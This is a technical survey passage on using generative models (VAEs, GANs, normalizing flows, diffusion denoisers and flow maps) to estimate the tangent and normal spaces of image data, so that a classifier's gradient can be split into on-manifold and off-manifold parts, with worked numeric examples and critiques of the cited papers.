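Jacobian-vector products give one column of J_g per forward pass, so a decoder with ten latent numbers needs ten passes. Bordt and colleagues' published code backpropagates from each pixel separately, which takes 1,024 backward passes for a 32 × 32 greyscale image. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (2021) approximates each column by shifting one latent number slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the shift, which also takes roughly one decoder run per latent number.

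### Generating a dataset with a known manifold

Bordt and colleagues use decoders in two ways. In their "generative approach", they create a new dataset and know its manifold exactly, because a decoder produced every image. The decoder comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds noise to the latent codes during training and keeps their distribution close to a standard normal one. Decoding random numbers from that distribution then gives plausible images. The procedure has four steps:

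1. Train a VAE with k latent numbers on the real images.
2. Train an auxiliary classifier to predict the original labels from the latent codes and reconstructed images together.
3. Draw new latent codes from a standard normal distribution, decode them and label the results with the auxiliary classifier.
4. Compute the columns of J_g at each new code. They span the tangent space at the corresponding image.

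The 32 × 32 digit images from the earlier examples form a dataset called MNIST32, whose VAE had ten latent numbers. The auxiliary classifier reproduced the original labels of 96 per cent of the test images. To improve image quality, Bordt and colleagues accepted each generated image with probability p², where p was a classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This filtering changes how densely the data cover the surface but not its tangent spaces.

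The 256 × 256 version adds a layer to the decoder that enlarges its output. The enlargement is linear, so the new tangent vectors are enlarged copies of the original ones.

These tangent spaces are correct even if the VAE models handwriting poorly, because the classifier learns only from the generated images. But the results apply to a classifier of artificial digits with exactly ten degrees of freedom. Real digits may have many more, and the artificial ones may lack fine detail that classifiers of real digits rely on.

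The approach also doesn't extend easily to photographs. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best VAEs need almost as many latent dimensions as pixels. When k = d, every direction is tangent, so the normal component is always zero.

### Replacing images with their reconstructions

For photographs, Bordt and colleagues use a "reconstructive approach". They train an autoencoder on the real images and replace each image with its reconstruction g(h(x)), keeping the original label. They then train the classifier on the reconstructions and use the decoder to compute the tangent space at each one. For CIFAR-10, they use 144 latent dimensions, and the classifier reaches 94.1 per cent accuracy. The table shows the dimensions of five of their six datasets.

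| Dataset | Approach | d | k | √(k/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | Generative | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 | Generative | 65,536 | 10 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reconstructive | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | Reconstructive | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
| Retina photographs | Reconstructive | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

The last column is approximately the value of √s for a random vector. Bordt and colleagues use this value as the baseline for their measured shares. For the chest X-rays, they report a baseline of 0.20, but calculating it from their k and d gives 0.35.

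The reconstructions keep more of the variety of real photographs than generated images would. They also lie exactly on the decoder's surface, so the columns of J_g are tangent to that surface. But the surface may have more dimensions than the data. Random latent codes spread over all k dimensions of the latent space, while the codes of real images may occupy a much thinner region. If the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images vary in only 32 directions, 112 of the decoder's 144 tangent directions are normal to the data.

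Suppose k is really 32 and a classifier has a per-direction ratio R of 100. Counting 112 average normal directions as tangent lowers the measured R to (32 × 100 + 112)/144 = 23. The tangent share s rises only from 0.51 to 0.53, but its random baseline rises from 0.010 to 0.047, so comparing s with its baseline makes the classifier look less aligned with the data than it is.

Anders and colleagues also used autoencoders for CIFAR-10, because an image's nearest neighbours were not small variations of it. They projected the classifier's gradient at each original photograph onto the decoder's tangent space at its reconstruction, which is a slightly different image. They trained one autoencoder per class for three epochs. The method took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

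Their autoencoder was a VQ-VAE, which replaces each part of the latent code with the nearest entry in a learned list. The decoder therefore receives only entries from the list during training, while its Jacobian describes how its output responds to small changes around them. The reconstruction error does not directly measure that response.

### VAEs, GANs and normalizing flows

Any differentiable generator can serve as a manifold oracle, meaning a model that supplies tangent spaces for data whose true manifold is unknown. The three common kinds of generator differ in their latent dimension and in how one finds the latent code of a real image.

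| Model | Latent dimension | Code of a real image | Directions to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Chosen, usually below d | From the encoder, approximate | Those of unused latent numbers |
| GAN | Chosen, usually below d | From an added encoder or a search | Those with near-zero singular values |
| Normalizing flow | Equal to d | Exact | All but the leading k |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A standard GAN has no encoder. *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) calls an encoder indispensable for finding the latent code of a given image. It uses a VAE, which already has an encoder, and a localized GAN, which takes a real image as an extra input and generates variations of it.

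*Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) adds an encoder to an ordinary GAN and uses the rows of the encoder's Jacobian as tangent vectors. Backpropagation computes these rows efficiently when the latent code has few dimensions. But the generator only approximates the data manifold, and the encoder only approximately inverts the generator, so the paper keeps only the dominant directions. Finding these with an SVD at every image would take a lot of computation, so the paper instead trains another small network to compress the latent code to ten numbers and differentiates those.

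Another risk of using encoder rows is that they may not span the tangent space, even when reconstruction is perfect. In the three-output example, an encoder that returns the first two coordinates recovers z₁ and z₂ perfectly for every output of the decoder. Its Jacobian has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span a plane at about 66° to the true tangent plane. A contraction penalty constrains the normal part of the encoder's Jacobian, which perfect reconstruction leaves free. Among all encoder Jacobians that recover small changes in z exactly, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm has its rows in the tangent space. In this example its squared norm is 7/6, compared with 2 for the encoder that returns the first two coordinates.

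A normalizing flow is an invertible network, so every image has exactly one latent code and the reconstruction is perfect. But invertibility requires as many latent dimensions as pixels, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian span the whole input space. Without a cut-off, every gradient therefore has a tangent share of 1.

Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, rank a flow's latent variables so that one can choose a cut-off. Writing J_i for the i-th column of the decoder's Jacobian, they assign latent variable i the "manifold entropy"

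H_i = ½(1 + log 2π) + E[log ‖J_i‖],

where the average is over all latent codes. For Gaussian data decomposed by PCA, H_i is the logarithm of the standard deviation along a principal component plus a constant. A tangent direction with standard deviation 1 and a normal one with standard deviation 0.01 therefore differ by log 100, or about 4.6.

This ranking is an average over the whole dataset, but a latent number can be tangent in one place and normal in another. Galperin and Köthe illustrate this with data on two crescents in the plane. One of their models fits the data as accurately as the others, but one of its latent numbers runs along the upper crescent and the other along the lower, so keeping only one gives a tangent direction on one crescent and a normal direction on the other. An SVD of the Jacobian at each point would avoid this because it ranks the directions locally.

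### Why good reconstructions can have wrong tangents

Anders and colleagues prove that a decoder gives the correct tangent space if the autoencoder reproduces every point of the data manifold exactly and every decoder output lies on that manifold. They say they have no rigorous proof for real, imperfectly trained autoencoders.

If g(h(x)) = x everywhere on the manifold, then by the chain rule J_g J_h v = v for every tangent vector v. Each v is therefore a combination of the columns of J_g, so their span contains the whole tangent space. If every decoder output also lies on the manifold, the columns are tangent too, and their span is exactly the tangent space. Exact reconstruction alone is not enough, because a flow reconstructs every point exactly but the columns of its J_g span the whole ambient space.

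*Geometry and Generalization* (2021) points out that an autoencoder's Jacobian need not preserve tangent vectors, even when the reconstruction error is small. If the reconstruction is x + e(x), the Jacobian J_g J_h maps a tangent vector v to v plus the derivative of e along v, which can be large even where e(x) is small.

For example, suppose that the data lie on the unit circle and the decoder outputs the point at angle t and radius 1 + 0.01 sin(100t). Every output is within 0.01 of the circle, and the decoder can reconstruct every data point to within 0.01. But the radius changes at a rate of cos(100t), so the curve has slopes of up to about 1 relative to the circle. Its tangent direction therefore differs from the circle's by up to 45°, and by about 31° on average.

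A small reconstruction error limits the tangent error if the decoder's surface is also smooth. In one dimension, if the error is at most ε and its second derivative along the curve is at most C, its slope is at most √(2εC). With ε = 0.01 and C = 1, this is 0.14, or 8°. In the wobbling example, C is 100, so the bound rises to 1.4. Even a very small reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee accurate tangent directions on its own.

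There is some reason to expect decoders to be smooth. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that found mostly low curvature in the surfaces of deep generative models. The noise in a VAE's latent codes also discourages rapid oscillations in its decoder, which has to produce nearly the same image from neighbouring codes. These reasons make a 31° error less likely but do not give a numerical limit for any particular decoder.

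An incorrect latent dimension causes errors even on a smooth surface. If the dimension is too small, the decoder blurs out fine detail, so realistic changes in texture count as normal to the surface, and a classifier that relies on texture appears to respond mainly to off-manifold changes. If it is too large, the surface includes unrealistic variations. Anders and colleagues chose the number of directions by checking how well those directions reconstructed the images. But adding a direction to a subspace never increases the error of projecting an image onto it, even if the direction is normal to the data, so the error curve suggests a value of k only if it levels off clearly.

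A continuous decoder also produces a connected surface, while the images of different digits may lie on separate surfaces. In that case, the decoder's surface also includes images between the digits, such as one halfway between a 3 and an 8. Bordt and colleagues' rejection step should remove many of these images, since classifiers tend to be less confident about them.

### Checking a decoder's tangent space

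Small shifts and rotations of an image give tangent directions without a generative model, so they can be used to check a decoder's tangent space. If v is the difference between a slightly shifted image and the original, ‖P_T v‖²/‖v‖² should be close to 1. For a random vector and the 144-dimensional CIFAR-10 decoder, the ratio would average 0.047. A low ratio for v indicates that the decoder has missed a tangent direction. A high ratio does not rule out surplus directions, because a flow without a cut-off always gives a ratio of exactly 1.

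Comparing two separately trained models can reveal surplus directions as well as missing ones. If U_a and U_b are orthonormal bases for the tangent spaces the two models estimate at the same image, the singular values of U_aᵀU_b are the cosines of the principal angles between those spaces. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* reports the sine of the largest of these angles when it compares estimated and true tangent spaces. That sine is 1 even when two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions and only their remaining directions are perpendicular, so it is better to look at all ten angles.

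Galperin and Köthe propose comparing individual columns from two models by averaging −log sin θ, where θ is the angle between the columns. This measure is 0 for perpendicular columns, 0.69 at 30°, and infinite for parallel columns. It suits their question of whether two models have learned the same features, but it can be misleading for tangent spaces because two models can describe the same plane using different pairs of directions.

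Bordt and colleagues repeated the MNIST32 procedure ten times, retraining the autoencoder and drawing a new dataset each time. In nine of the repetitions, four kinds of gradient-based heatmap kept the same order of alignment with the tangent space. In the other, none of the methods seemed to improve on the plain gradient. The repetitions support their comparison of heatmaps on artificial digits, but do not test whether the autoencoder's tangent spaces match those of real digits. Autoencoders with the same architecture may also share the same errors.

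Classification accuracy is another indirect test. *Autoencoders for a manifold learning problem with a Jacobian rank constraint* (2023) evaluates the manifolds it learns by the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers and of Rifai and colleagues' method. Accuracy also depends on feature quality and classifier training, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the tangent directions are more accurate.

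A decoder's tangent space can be checked directly on images whose true tangent space is known. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) generates 32 × 32 pictures of one blurred spot moving round a circle (k = 1) or two spots moving independently (k = 2), and derives their tangent spaces from formulas. The paper uses these pictures to test a diffusion model, because the true P_T of medical images is unknown. One could train an autoencoder on the same pictures and measure the angle between its decoder's tangent space and the true one. A small angle would show that the decoder's tangent space is accurate for images with one or two degrees of freedom, but a decoder with 144 latent numbers could still fail on photographs.

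## Tangent and normal spaces from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Unlike most decoders, it works in the full d-dimensional input space, so it doesn't require choosing a latent dimension before training. To remove noise well, the network must treat changes that occur between real images differently from changes that do not, and this difference reveals the tangent and normal directions.

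### The score and the denoiser

During training, a program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image y, and the network has to recover y from the noisy image x. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of all clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability:

D(x) = E[y | x].

This function is the ideal denoiser, which a trained network approximates. The score is the gradient of log p_σ(x), where p_σ is the density of the noisy images. The two are related by

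D(x) = x + σ² ∇log p_σ(x).

The density p_σ(x) is an average of Gaussian densities centred on the clean images y. The gradient of each Gaussian density is the density itself times (y − x)/σ². Averaging these gradients and dividing by p_σ(x) gives the score as a weighted average, E[y − x | x]/σ². This is the step from the noisy image to the denoised one, divided by σ², so a network that computes either the score or the denoised image also supplies the other.

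### Why the score is almost normal at low noise

Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of the plane with variance 1. The noisy data have variance 1 + σ² horizontally and σ² vertically, so the score at (x₁, x₂) is (−x₁/(1 + σ²), −x₂/σ²). With σ = 0.01, a typical noisy point is (1, 0.01), where the score is about (−1, −100). This vector points back toward the axis, within 0.6° of the normal direction. The tangent part depends on how the data density changes along the axis and hardly changes as σ shrinks, while the normal part at a typical noisy point grows as 1/σ.

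Stanczuk and colleagues prove a similar result for curved manifolds. At any fixed point close enough to the manifold, the angle between the score and the direction to the nearest manifold point goes to zero as the noise goes to zero. They assume that the manifold is compact, that all clean data lie exactly on it, and that the density along it is smooth and bounded away from zero.

Their procedure for finding the normal space at an image has four steps:

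1. Add small Gaussian noise to the image 4d times, which gives 4d points around it.
2. Evaluate the score at each point and store the results as the columns of a matrix.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of this matrix.
4. Find the largest drop between successive singular values. The left singular vectors before the drop span the normal space, and the k vectors after it span the tangent space.

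Many points are necessary because each score is a single vector, while the normal space has d − k dimensions.

On spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the procedure gave estimates of 11 and 51. On a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it correctly gave 1, while local PCA gave 32. These tests check the number of tangent directions but not their angles, and an estimated tangent space can have the right k and still be tilted. For complicated datasets, the position of the drop also varied between images. The largest k over many images was the most accurate, but splitting a Jacobian requires the right k at each image.

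The manifold's radius of curvature also has to be well above the typical distance between an image and its perturbed copies. For an MNIST image, with d = 784, this distance is 28σ, so the noise has to be smaller than Stanczuk and colleagues suggest. They state that over 99 per cent of the perturbed points lie within 3σ of the image, which is true only in one dimension. At the lowest noise level of their MNIST model, σ = 0.009, the typical distance is 0.25.

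### The denoiser's Jacobian

The derivatives of the denoiser provide the tangent space more directly. Let H be the d × d Jacobian of D at x. Moving x changes the weights in the average E[y | x]. The logarithm of the weight of a clean image y changes at the rate (y − D(x))/σ², so

H = E[y (y − D(x))ᵀ | x] / σ² = Cov(y | x) / σ².

The ideal denoiser's Jacobian is thus 1/σ² times the posterior covariance, which is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x. The Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. At low noise, these clean images all lie on a small piece of the manifold, so they differ mainly in tangent directions. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) points out that small eigenvalues mark directions in which a small change to the noisy input has no effect on the denoised output.

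For Gaussian data with variance v in some direction, the eigenvalue is v/(v + σ²), the same factor as in Kim and colleagues' encoders. With σ = 0.1, the eigenvalue is about 0.99 for v = 1 and 0.01 for v = 0.0001, so the denoiser keeps almost all of a change in the first direction and removes almost all of a change in the second.

*Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a smooth, compact manifold without boundary, H approaches the tangent projector P_T at points on the manifold as σ goes to zero. At a point off the manifold, H approaches the derivative of the map to the nearest manifold point. This derivative also has the tangent space as its range, but its nonzero eigenvalues need not be 1. For example, if the manifold is a circle of radius 1, a small tangent step at distance 1.1 from the centre moves the nearest point about 0.91 times as far.

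Kharitenko and colleagues keep an optimisation on the data manifold by multiplying the gradient of the objective by H and stepping along the result. They use this, for example, to find realistic car trajectories that track a reference path. Multiplying the gradient of a classifier's output by H would likewise give the gradient's tangent part, without first finding U or choosing k.

### Noise level as the choice of scale

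The Gaussian eigenvalue passes 0.5 when the standard deviation of the data, √v, equals σ. A direction therefore counts as tangent if the data's standard deviation along it is greater than σ, and as normal if it is less. The table shows this for a dataset with 784 coordinates, ten with variance 1 and 774 with variance 0.0001.

| σ | Eigenvalue for v = 1 | Eigenvalue for v = 0.0001 | Sum of all eigenvalues |
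|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 17.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 397 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 776 |

The sum of the eigenvalues acts as an effective number of tangent directions. It also equals the ideal denoiser's mean squared error divided by σ², because that error is the trace of the posterior covariance. *EigenScore* (2025) uses this relation to estimate the error from the leading eigenvalues. Even at σ = 0.1, the many directions with small eigenvalues add 7.7 to the sum.

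This dependence on scale may explain part of the disagreement over MNIST's dimension. At σ = 0.009, even faint variation counts as tangent. Neighbour-based estimates depend on the distances between different handwritten digits, which are much larger, so faint variation hardly affects them.

The result of a split can depend on the noise level σ. Suppose a classifier's gradient has a component of 3 in a direction with v = 1 and a component of 4 in a direction with v = 0.0001. With a cut-off at 0.5, the tangent share is 9/25 = 0.36 at σ = 0.1 and 1 at σ = 0.001, even though the classifier and the data are the same. A tangent share computed with a diffusion model therefore means little unless σ is reported with it.

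We can avoid the cut-off by using the eigenvalues as weights:

s_σ = tr(J H Jᵀ) / ‖J‖²_F.

The normal share uses I − H instead of H, so the two shares sum to 1. In the example, s_σ is 0.36 at σ = 0.1, 0.68 at σ = 0.01 and 0.99 at σ = 0.001. A per-direction ratio can use the sum of the eigenvalues in place of k.

To interpret a test with isotropic noise, it makes sense to give the diffusion model the same σ as the test. The tangent directions are then those in which real images vary by more than the test noise. This works only if σ is small enough for the manifold to be nearly flat over the distances involved.

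### Lost dimensions under memorization

A diffusion model is trained on a finite set of images, and the ideal denoiser for that set alone is a weighted average of them. When σ is much smaller than the distances between these images, the one nearest the noisy input receives nearly all the weight.

Suppose the data fill a line evenly but the training set contains only the points −0.5 and 0.5. The ideal denoiser for this set is D(x) = 0.5 tanh(0.5x/σ²). At σ = 0.1, its derivative is 25 halfway between the points and almost zero at the points themselves, although it should be about 1 at all three locations. A network that fitted this set perfectly would therefore make the true tangent direction look normal at every training point.

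Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Losing dimensions*, studied how this happens in trained networks. They first refined Stanczuk and colleagues' procedure by replacing the 4d independent perturbations with d mutually perpendicular random directions, which reduces the statistical noise. Dividing the resulting changes in the score by the step length gives a smoothed estimate of the score's Jacobian. For most of the image datasets, they subtracted the score at x − ε from the score at x + ε, which cancels errors proportional to the square of the step.

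For photographs, the drop in the singular values is often hard to see, so Achilli and colleagues look for the place where the curve bends most sharply. They choose the settings for this rule for each dataset, so the estimated k depends partly on their choices. For CIFAR-10, they skip the first 1,000 singular values and look for bends more than ten times as sharp as the median.

They applied the method to diffusion models trained on subsets of five image collections, from two images up to the full dataset. The estimated dimension was stable for training sets of about 10,000 images or more. It fell gradually as the training set shrank from 10,000 to 1,000 images and approached zero for smaller sets. They report taking these measurements around the origin of pixel space, so the results do not directly show how many dimensions remain at individual training images.

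An experiment on data of known dimension shows which dimensions disappear. The data lay in a flat seven-dimensional subspace of a 30-dimensional space, with variance 1 in two directions and 0.3 in the other five. As the noise level fell, the manifold learned by a network trained on 500 points first appeared two-dimensional, then seven-dimensional, which is correct, and finally five-dimensional. The two lost directions were those with the largest variance, because the training points lie furthest apart along them.

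For linear data like these, Achilli and colleagues derive an approximate noise variance at which memorization begins at a point x:

t_c = √[ (r/2 + ω²) · d / (2 log N) ].

N is the number of training points, r is the average squared variance over the d coordinates, and ω² grows with the variance of the data in the direction of x. More data lowers t_c very slowly. In this approximation, halving t_c would take N⁴ points, so a training set of 10,000 would have to grow to 10¹⁶. The formula applies to a score that fits the training set exactly, and real networks can do better because they smooth over gaps between training images.

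Lost tangent dimensions can badly distort the split. In the 30-dimensional example, if a classifier has a per-direction ratio R of 100, counting the two vanished directions as normal lowers the measured R to 11 and the tangent share s from 0.97 to 0.69. Comparing the estimated k at training and held-out images would help detect this, since a memorizing model should have fewer tangent directions near its training images.

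### Measuring lengths with the score's Jacobian

The score's Jacobian, A = (H − I)/σ², has the same eigenvectors as H, but its small singular values belong to the tangent directions. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) uses A to define a measure of length in which a small step u has squared length uᵀAᵀAu. In the Gaussian example at σ = 0.1, a unit step has length 0.99 in a direction with variance v = 1 and 99 in a direction with v = 0.0001. Short paths under this measure therefore run along the manifold or parallel to it.

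They use the measure to correct guidance, the extra push that makes a generated image match a text prompt. Guidance can push the image off the manifold, so they replace the push g by the solution h of

(I + λAᵀA) h = g.

With λ = 0.01, this multiplies the component with v = 1 by 0.99 and the component with v = 0.0001 by 0.01, so it acts as a soft tangent projection. In practice, they take only one step of an iterative solver. They report that image quality improves and that the images match the prompt as well as before. The improvement suggests that the correction removes unrealistic changes, but it is not a measurement of the angle between the estimated and true tangent spaces.

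Saito and Matsubara work at intermediate noise levels, where the gap between tangent and normal singular values is only moderate. Reducing σ would widen the gap for an ideal denoiser but can make a trained one unreliable. The score is the denoising step divided by σ², so at σ = 0.01 an error of 0.001 in the denoised image becomes an error of 10 in the score. Few training inputs also lie further from the data than about σ√d, so the network's derivatives there depend on how it extrapolates.

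### Tangents from generated neighbours

A diffusion model can also supply the close neighbours that local PCA needs. *GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the initial noise from which the model generates an image, generates a new image from each perturbed noise, and applies PCA to the differences between the new images and the original. This avoids computing any Jacobian.

They compared the two approaches on points along a parabola in the plane, using a small diffusion model. The Jacobian method estimated the tangent as the leading left singular vector of the denoiser's Jacobian. The tangent line estimated from generated neighbours was closer to the true one. This is weak evidence about images, because they show the result in a plot without giving the angle errors, and a curve in the plane has only one tangent direction. They attribute the Jacobian method's worse estimate to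 the denoiser mostly refining fine texture at low noise, which spreads its sensitivity over many directions.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the error. If T is the true tangent space and S is the space spanned by the differences, the sine of the largest angle between S and T is at most

(Lρ‖Ξ‖ + Cκδ‖Ξ‖² + C′δ²‖Ξ‖³) / m.

Here ρ is the largest distance between a generated image and the manifold, κ is the curvature, δ is the perturbation size and Ξ is the matrix of perturbation directions. L, C and C′ are constants, and m measures how strongly the generated images move along the manifold in response to the perturbations. The bound requires that δ and ρ are small and that there are no more differences than tangent directions. Since ‖Ξ‖ grows roughly as √d for random perturbations, the bound is looser for larger images.

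With ten perturbations of a face image, this method took 8.4 seconds on one GPU, compared with 20.4 seconds to set up a Jacobian-based editing method. With 20 perturbations, it took 18.9 seconds. Ten or 20 directions are enough to edit a face, but splitting a Jacobian requires the whole tangent space. At the same rate, 150 directions would take more than two minutes per image.

### Flow maps

Some recent generators learn a flow map, a function X that takes a partly noisy image directly to the finished one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, prove that if the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold, the transposed Jacobian of X removes the normal part of any vector:

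(∇X)ᵀ v = (∇X)ᵀ P_T v.

As with a decoder's Jacobian, every column of ∇X is then a tangent vector, so its dot product with a normal vector is zero.

Huang and colleagues use this result to steer generation towards images with a high reward, such as a score for visual appeal. They multiply the reward's gradient by (∇X)ᵀ, so the gradient's normal part has no effect on the generated image. Their memory-saving version omits the Jacobian and loses this guarantee.

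(∇X)ᵀv is generally not the tangent part of v, although Huang and colleagues call the operation a projection. If ∇X has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), it turns v = (3, 4) into (6, 0), while the tangent part is (3, 0). Computing s would still require turning the columns of ∇X into perpendicular unit vectors. The exact-manifold condition is also an idealisation, because a flow with a smooth velocity field is invertible, so its Jacobian has no singular values that are exactly zero. For real images, Huang and colleagues expect small singular values in normal directions.

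### Computing the spaces for large images

For an image with 150,528 input numbers, Stanczuk and colleagues' procedure would need about 600,000 score evaluations, and the resulting matrix would take up about 360 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The full denoiser Jacobian would take up about 90. Iterative methods find the leading eigenvectors of H without storing it:

1. Start with n random vectors.
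2. Multiply each vector q by H, using the approximation Hq ≈ (D(x + δq) − D(x))/δ.
3. Make the results perpendicular and scale them to length one.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the vectors settle.

*On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) reports that the finite-difference approximation had a negligible effect on the eigenvectors and cut memory use to a sixth for an 80 × 92 patch. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, applied the method to ImageNet models with n = 10 and ten iterations, which takes about 100 forward passes per image. The number of iterations needed depends on the gap between the last tangent eigenvalue and the first normal one. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, a single iteration suppresses the normal direction by a factor of 99. If they are 0.99 and 0.9, ten iterations suppress it by a factor of only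 2.6.

Graikos and colleagues compared three models trained on the same images. The models that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, although the denoising errors of all three were hard to tell apart. All three approximate the same ideal denoiser, whose eigenvalues are fixed, so at least two must represent the geometry inaccurately. A low denoising error therefore does not show that a model's tangent spaces are accurate.

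These models also work on an autoencoder's compressed code rather than on pixels. Their eigenvectors are directions in code space, but a classifier takes pixels as input, so one first has to multiply the eigenvectors by the decoder's Jacobian. The decoder's errors therefore also affect the resulting tangent space.

The weighted share s_σ can be computed without finding eigenvectors. For each classifier output, with gradient g, it requires only gᵀHg, which takes one Jacobian-vector product with the denoiser. A ten-class classifier therefore needs ten products per image, regardless of image size.

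### Asymmetric Jacobians

The Jacobian H of a trained denoiser is usually not exactly symmetric, because nothing forces the network's output to match the gradient of a density. vᵀHv can also be negative for some directions v, which is impossible for a covariance matrix. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) checks for both problems at different noise levels, using products with H and Hᵀ to avoid storing the matrix.

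The choice between left and right singular vectors matters because they can differ when H is asymmetric. Suppose H has rows (1, 0.2) and (0, 0). The denoised output can move only along (1, 0), the leading left singular vector. The input direction with the strongest effect is the leading right singular vector, which is proportional to (1, 0.2) and 11° away. Zhang and colleagues use left singular vectors of the denoiser's Jacobian, while Saito and Matsubara use right singular vectors of the score's Jacobian. Both choices would give the same tangent space for an ideal denoiser, so the angle between the two estimated spaces is a useful check on a trained denoiser.

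The share s_σ depends only on the symmetric part of H, because gᵀHg = gᵀHᵀg for any g. It can still be wrong if that part has negative eigenvalues. Another remedy is to build symmetry into the network, as in *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024), where a single network both classifies and denoises. Its denoiser is the gradient of a scalar function, so the denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric. The Jacobian's leading eigenvectors show large-scale features of the image, and the last ones look like shapeless noise.

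### Use on classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a decomposition of a classifier's Jacobian that uses a diffusion model's tangent spaces. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues edit images with CLIP, a pair of networks that scores how well an image matches a text. They project the gradient of this score with respect to the image onto their estimated tangent space and move the image in the projected direction.

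When they skipped the projection for the prompt "an old male", the face hardly changed. They explain that most of the raw gradient was normal to the manifold and that the denoising steps between updates removed its effect. They do not report what fraction of the gradient was tangent. A network with R = 1 would also have a mostly normal gradient, so the result does not show whether R is above or below 1.

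## Data without a single well-defined tangent space

The projector P_T keeps k directions at each input, on the assumption that the data vary only in those directions. Real data may vary a little in every direction, lie on surfaces of different dimensions, lie on a surface that crosses itself, or consist of separate points. An estimation program still returns a projector in these cases, but that projector no longer simply keeps the directions along the data.

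### Thick data and the cut-off

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* uses the pointwise dimension, which is defined at a single point x. If μ(r) is the probability that a data point lies within distance r of x, the pointwise dimension is the limit of log μ(r)/log r as r shrinks to zero. Suppose the data evenly fill a strip 10 units long and 0.1 wide. Around a central point, doubling r from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the fraction of the data within distance r, so the strip looks one-dimensional at that scale. Doubling r from 0.01 to 0.02 quadruples the fraction, so the pointwise dimension is 2.

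Similarly, if even faint Gaussian noise affects every pixel, the pointwise dimension is d, so every direction is tangent and s = 1 for every network. To get a useful tangent space, one has to choose a variance threshold. P_T then keeps the directions in which the variance of nearby data exceeds the threshold, and the rest count as normal.

The choice hardly matters if the variances drop sharply at some point, but for photographs they often don't. Salvatore and colleagues plotted the covariance eigenvalues of CIFAR-10's truck images and found a broad distribution with a tail reaching below 10⁻⁶. Curvature adds to this spread because the covariance is computed over a whole class, but Achilli and colleagues also had trouble finding a clear drop when they looked at photographs locally.

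Suppose the local covariance matrix C has eigenvalues 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and the squared components of a network's gradient along the corresponding eigenvectors are 1, 2, 12, 4 and 1.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.95 | 4.8 |

A rule that keeps at least 90 per cent of the variance selects two tangent directions, and the network then appears about four times as sensitive per normal direction as per tangent direction. A rule that keeps at least 95 per cent selects three, and the network then appears twice as sensitive per tangent direction as per normal direction. The largest gap does not give a unique cut-off, because the eigenvalues fall by a factor of 5 after both the second and the fourth. Plotting s against the cut-off is more informative than any single value.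 Here, the plot would show that the conclusion depends on whether the third direction is classified as tangent or normal.

### Sensitivity weighted by the data covariance

We can avoid the cut-off by weighting each direction by the variance of the data in it. If v₁, …, v_d are the eigenvectors of C and λ₁, …, λ_d its eigenvalues, the weighted sensitivity is

tr(J C Jᵀ) = Σᵢ λᵢ‖Jvᵢ‖².

To first order, this is the variance of the network's output over the neighbouring data (summed over outputs if there are several). In the example it is 1 + 1 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 3.41. The third direction contributes 35 per cent, whether or not we call it tangent.

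Unlike s, the weighted sensitivity tr(J C Jᵀ) does not depend on the units of the input coordinates. If z = Ax for an invertible matrix A, the Jacobian becomes JA⁻¹ and the covariance becomes ACAᵀ, so A cancels in the product. In the earlier example of data on the line x₂ = x₁, changing the units of one coordinate moved s from 0.5 to 0.01 but would leave the weighted sensitivity unchanged.

The diffusion-based share s_σ is the weighted sensitivity computed with the posterior covariance instead of C, then divided by σ²‖J‖²_F. For Gaussian data with the same five eigenvalues, s_σ is 0.12 for σ² = 1, 0.50 for σ² = 0.1 and 0.88 for σ² = 0.01. The share still depends on the scale σ, but it changes smoothly with it.

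Weighting by C loses the normal part of the Jacobian, because a direction in which the data do not vary contributes nothing, however strongly the network responds to it. For example, the three functions that agreed on the circle all have the same weighted sensitivity in a small neighbourhood, even though their tangent shares were 0.64, 1 and 0.09.

The weighted sensitivity also mixes the network's sensitivity with the variance of the data. A direction with variance 1 and squared sensitivity 1 contributes as much as one with variance 0.01 and squared sensitivity 100. Because C grows with the size of the neighbourhood, values from different neighbourhoods are not comparable.

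Dividing by the expected response to isotropic noise with the same total variance removes the effect of overall size:

d · tr(J C Jᵀ) / (tr(C) · ‖J‖²_F).

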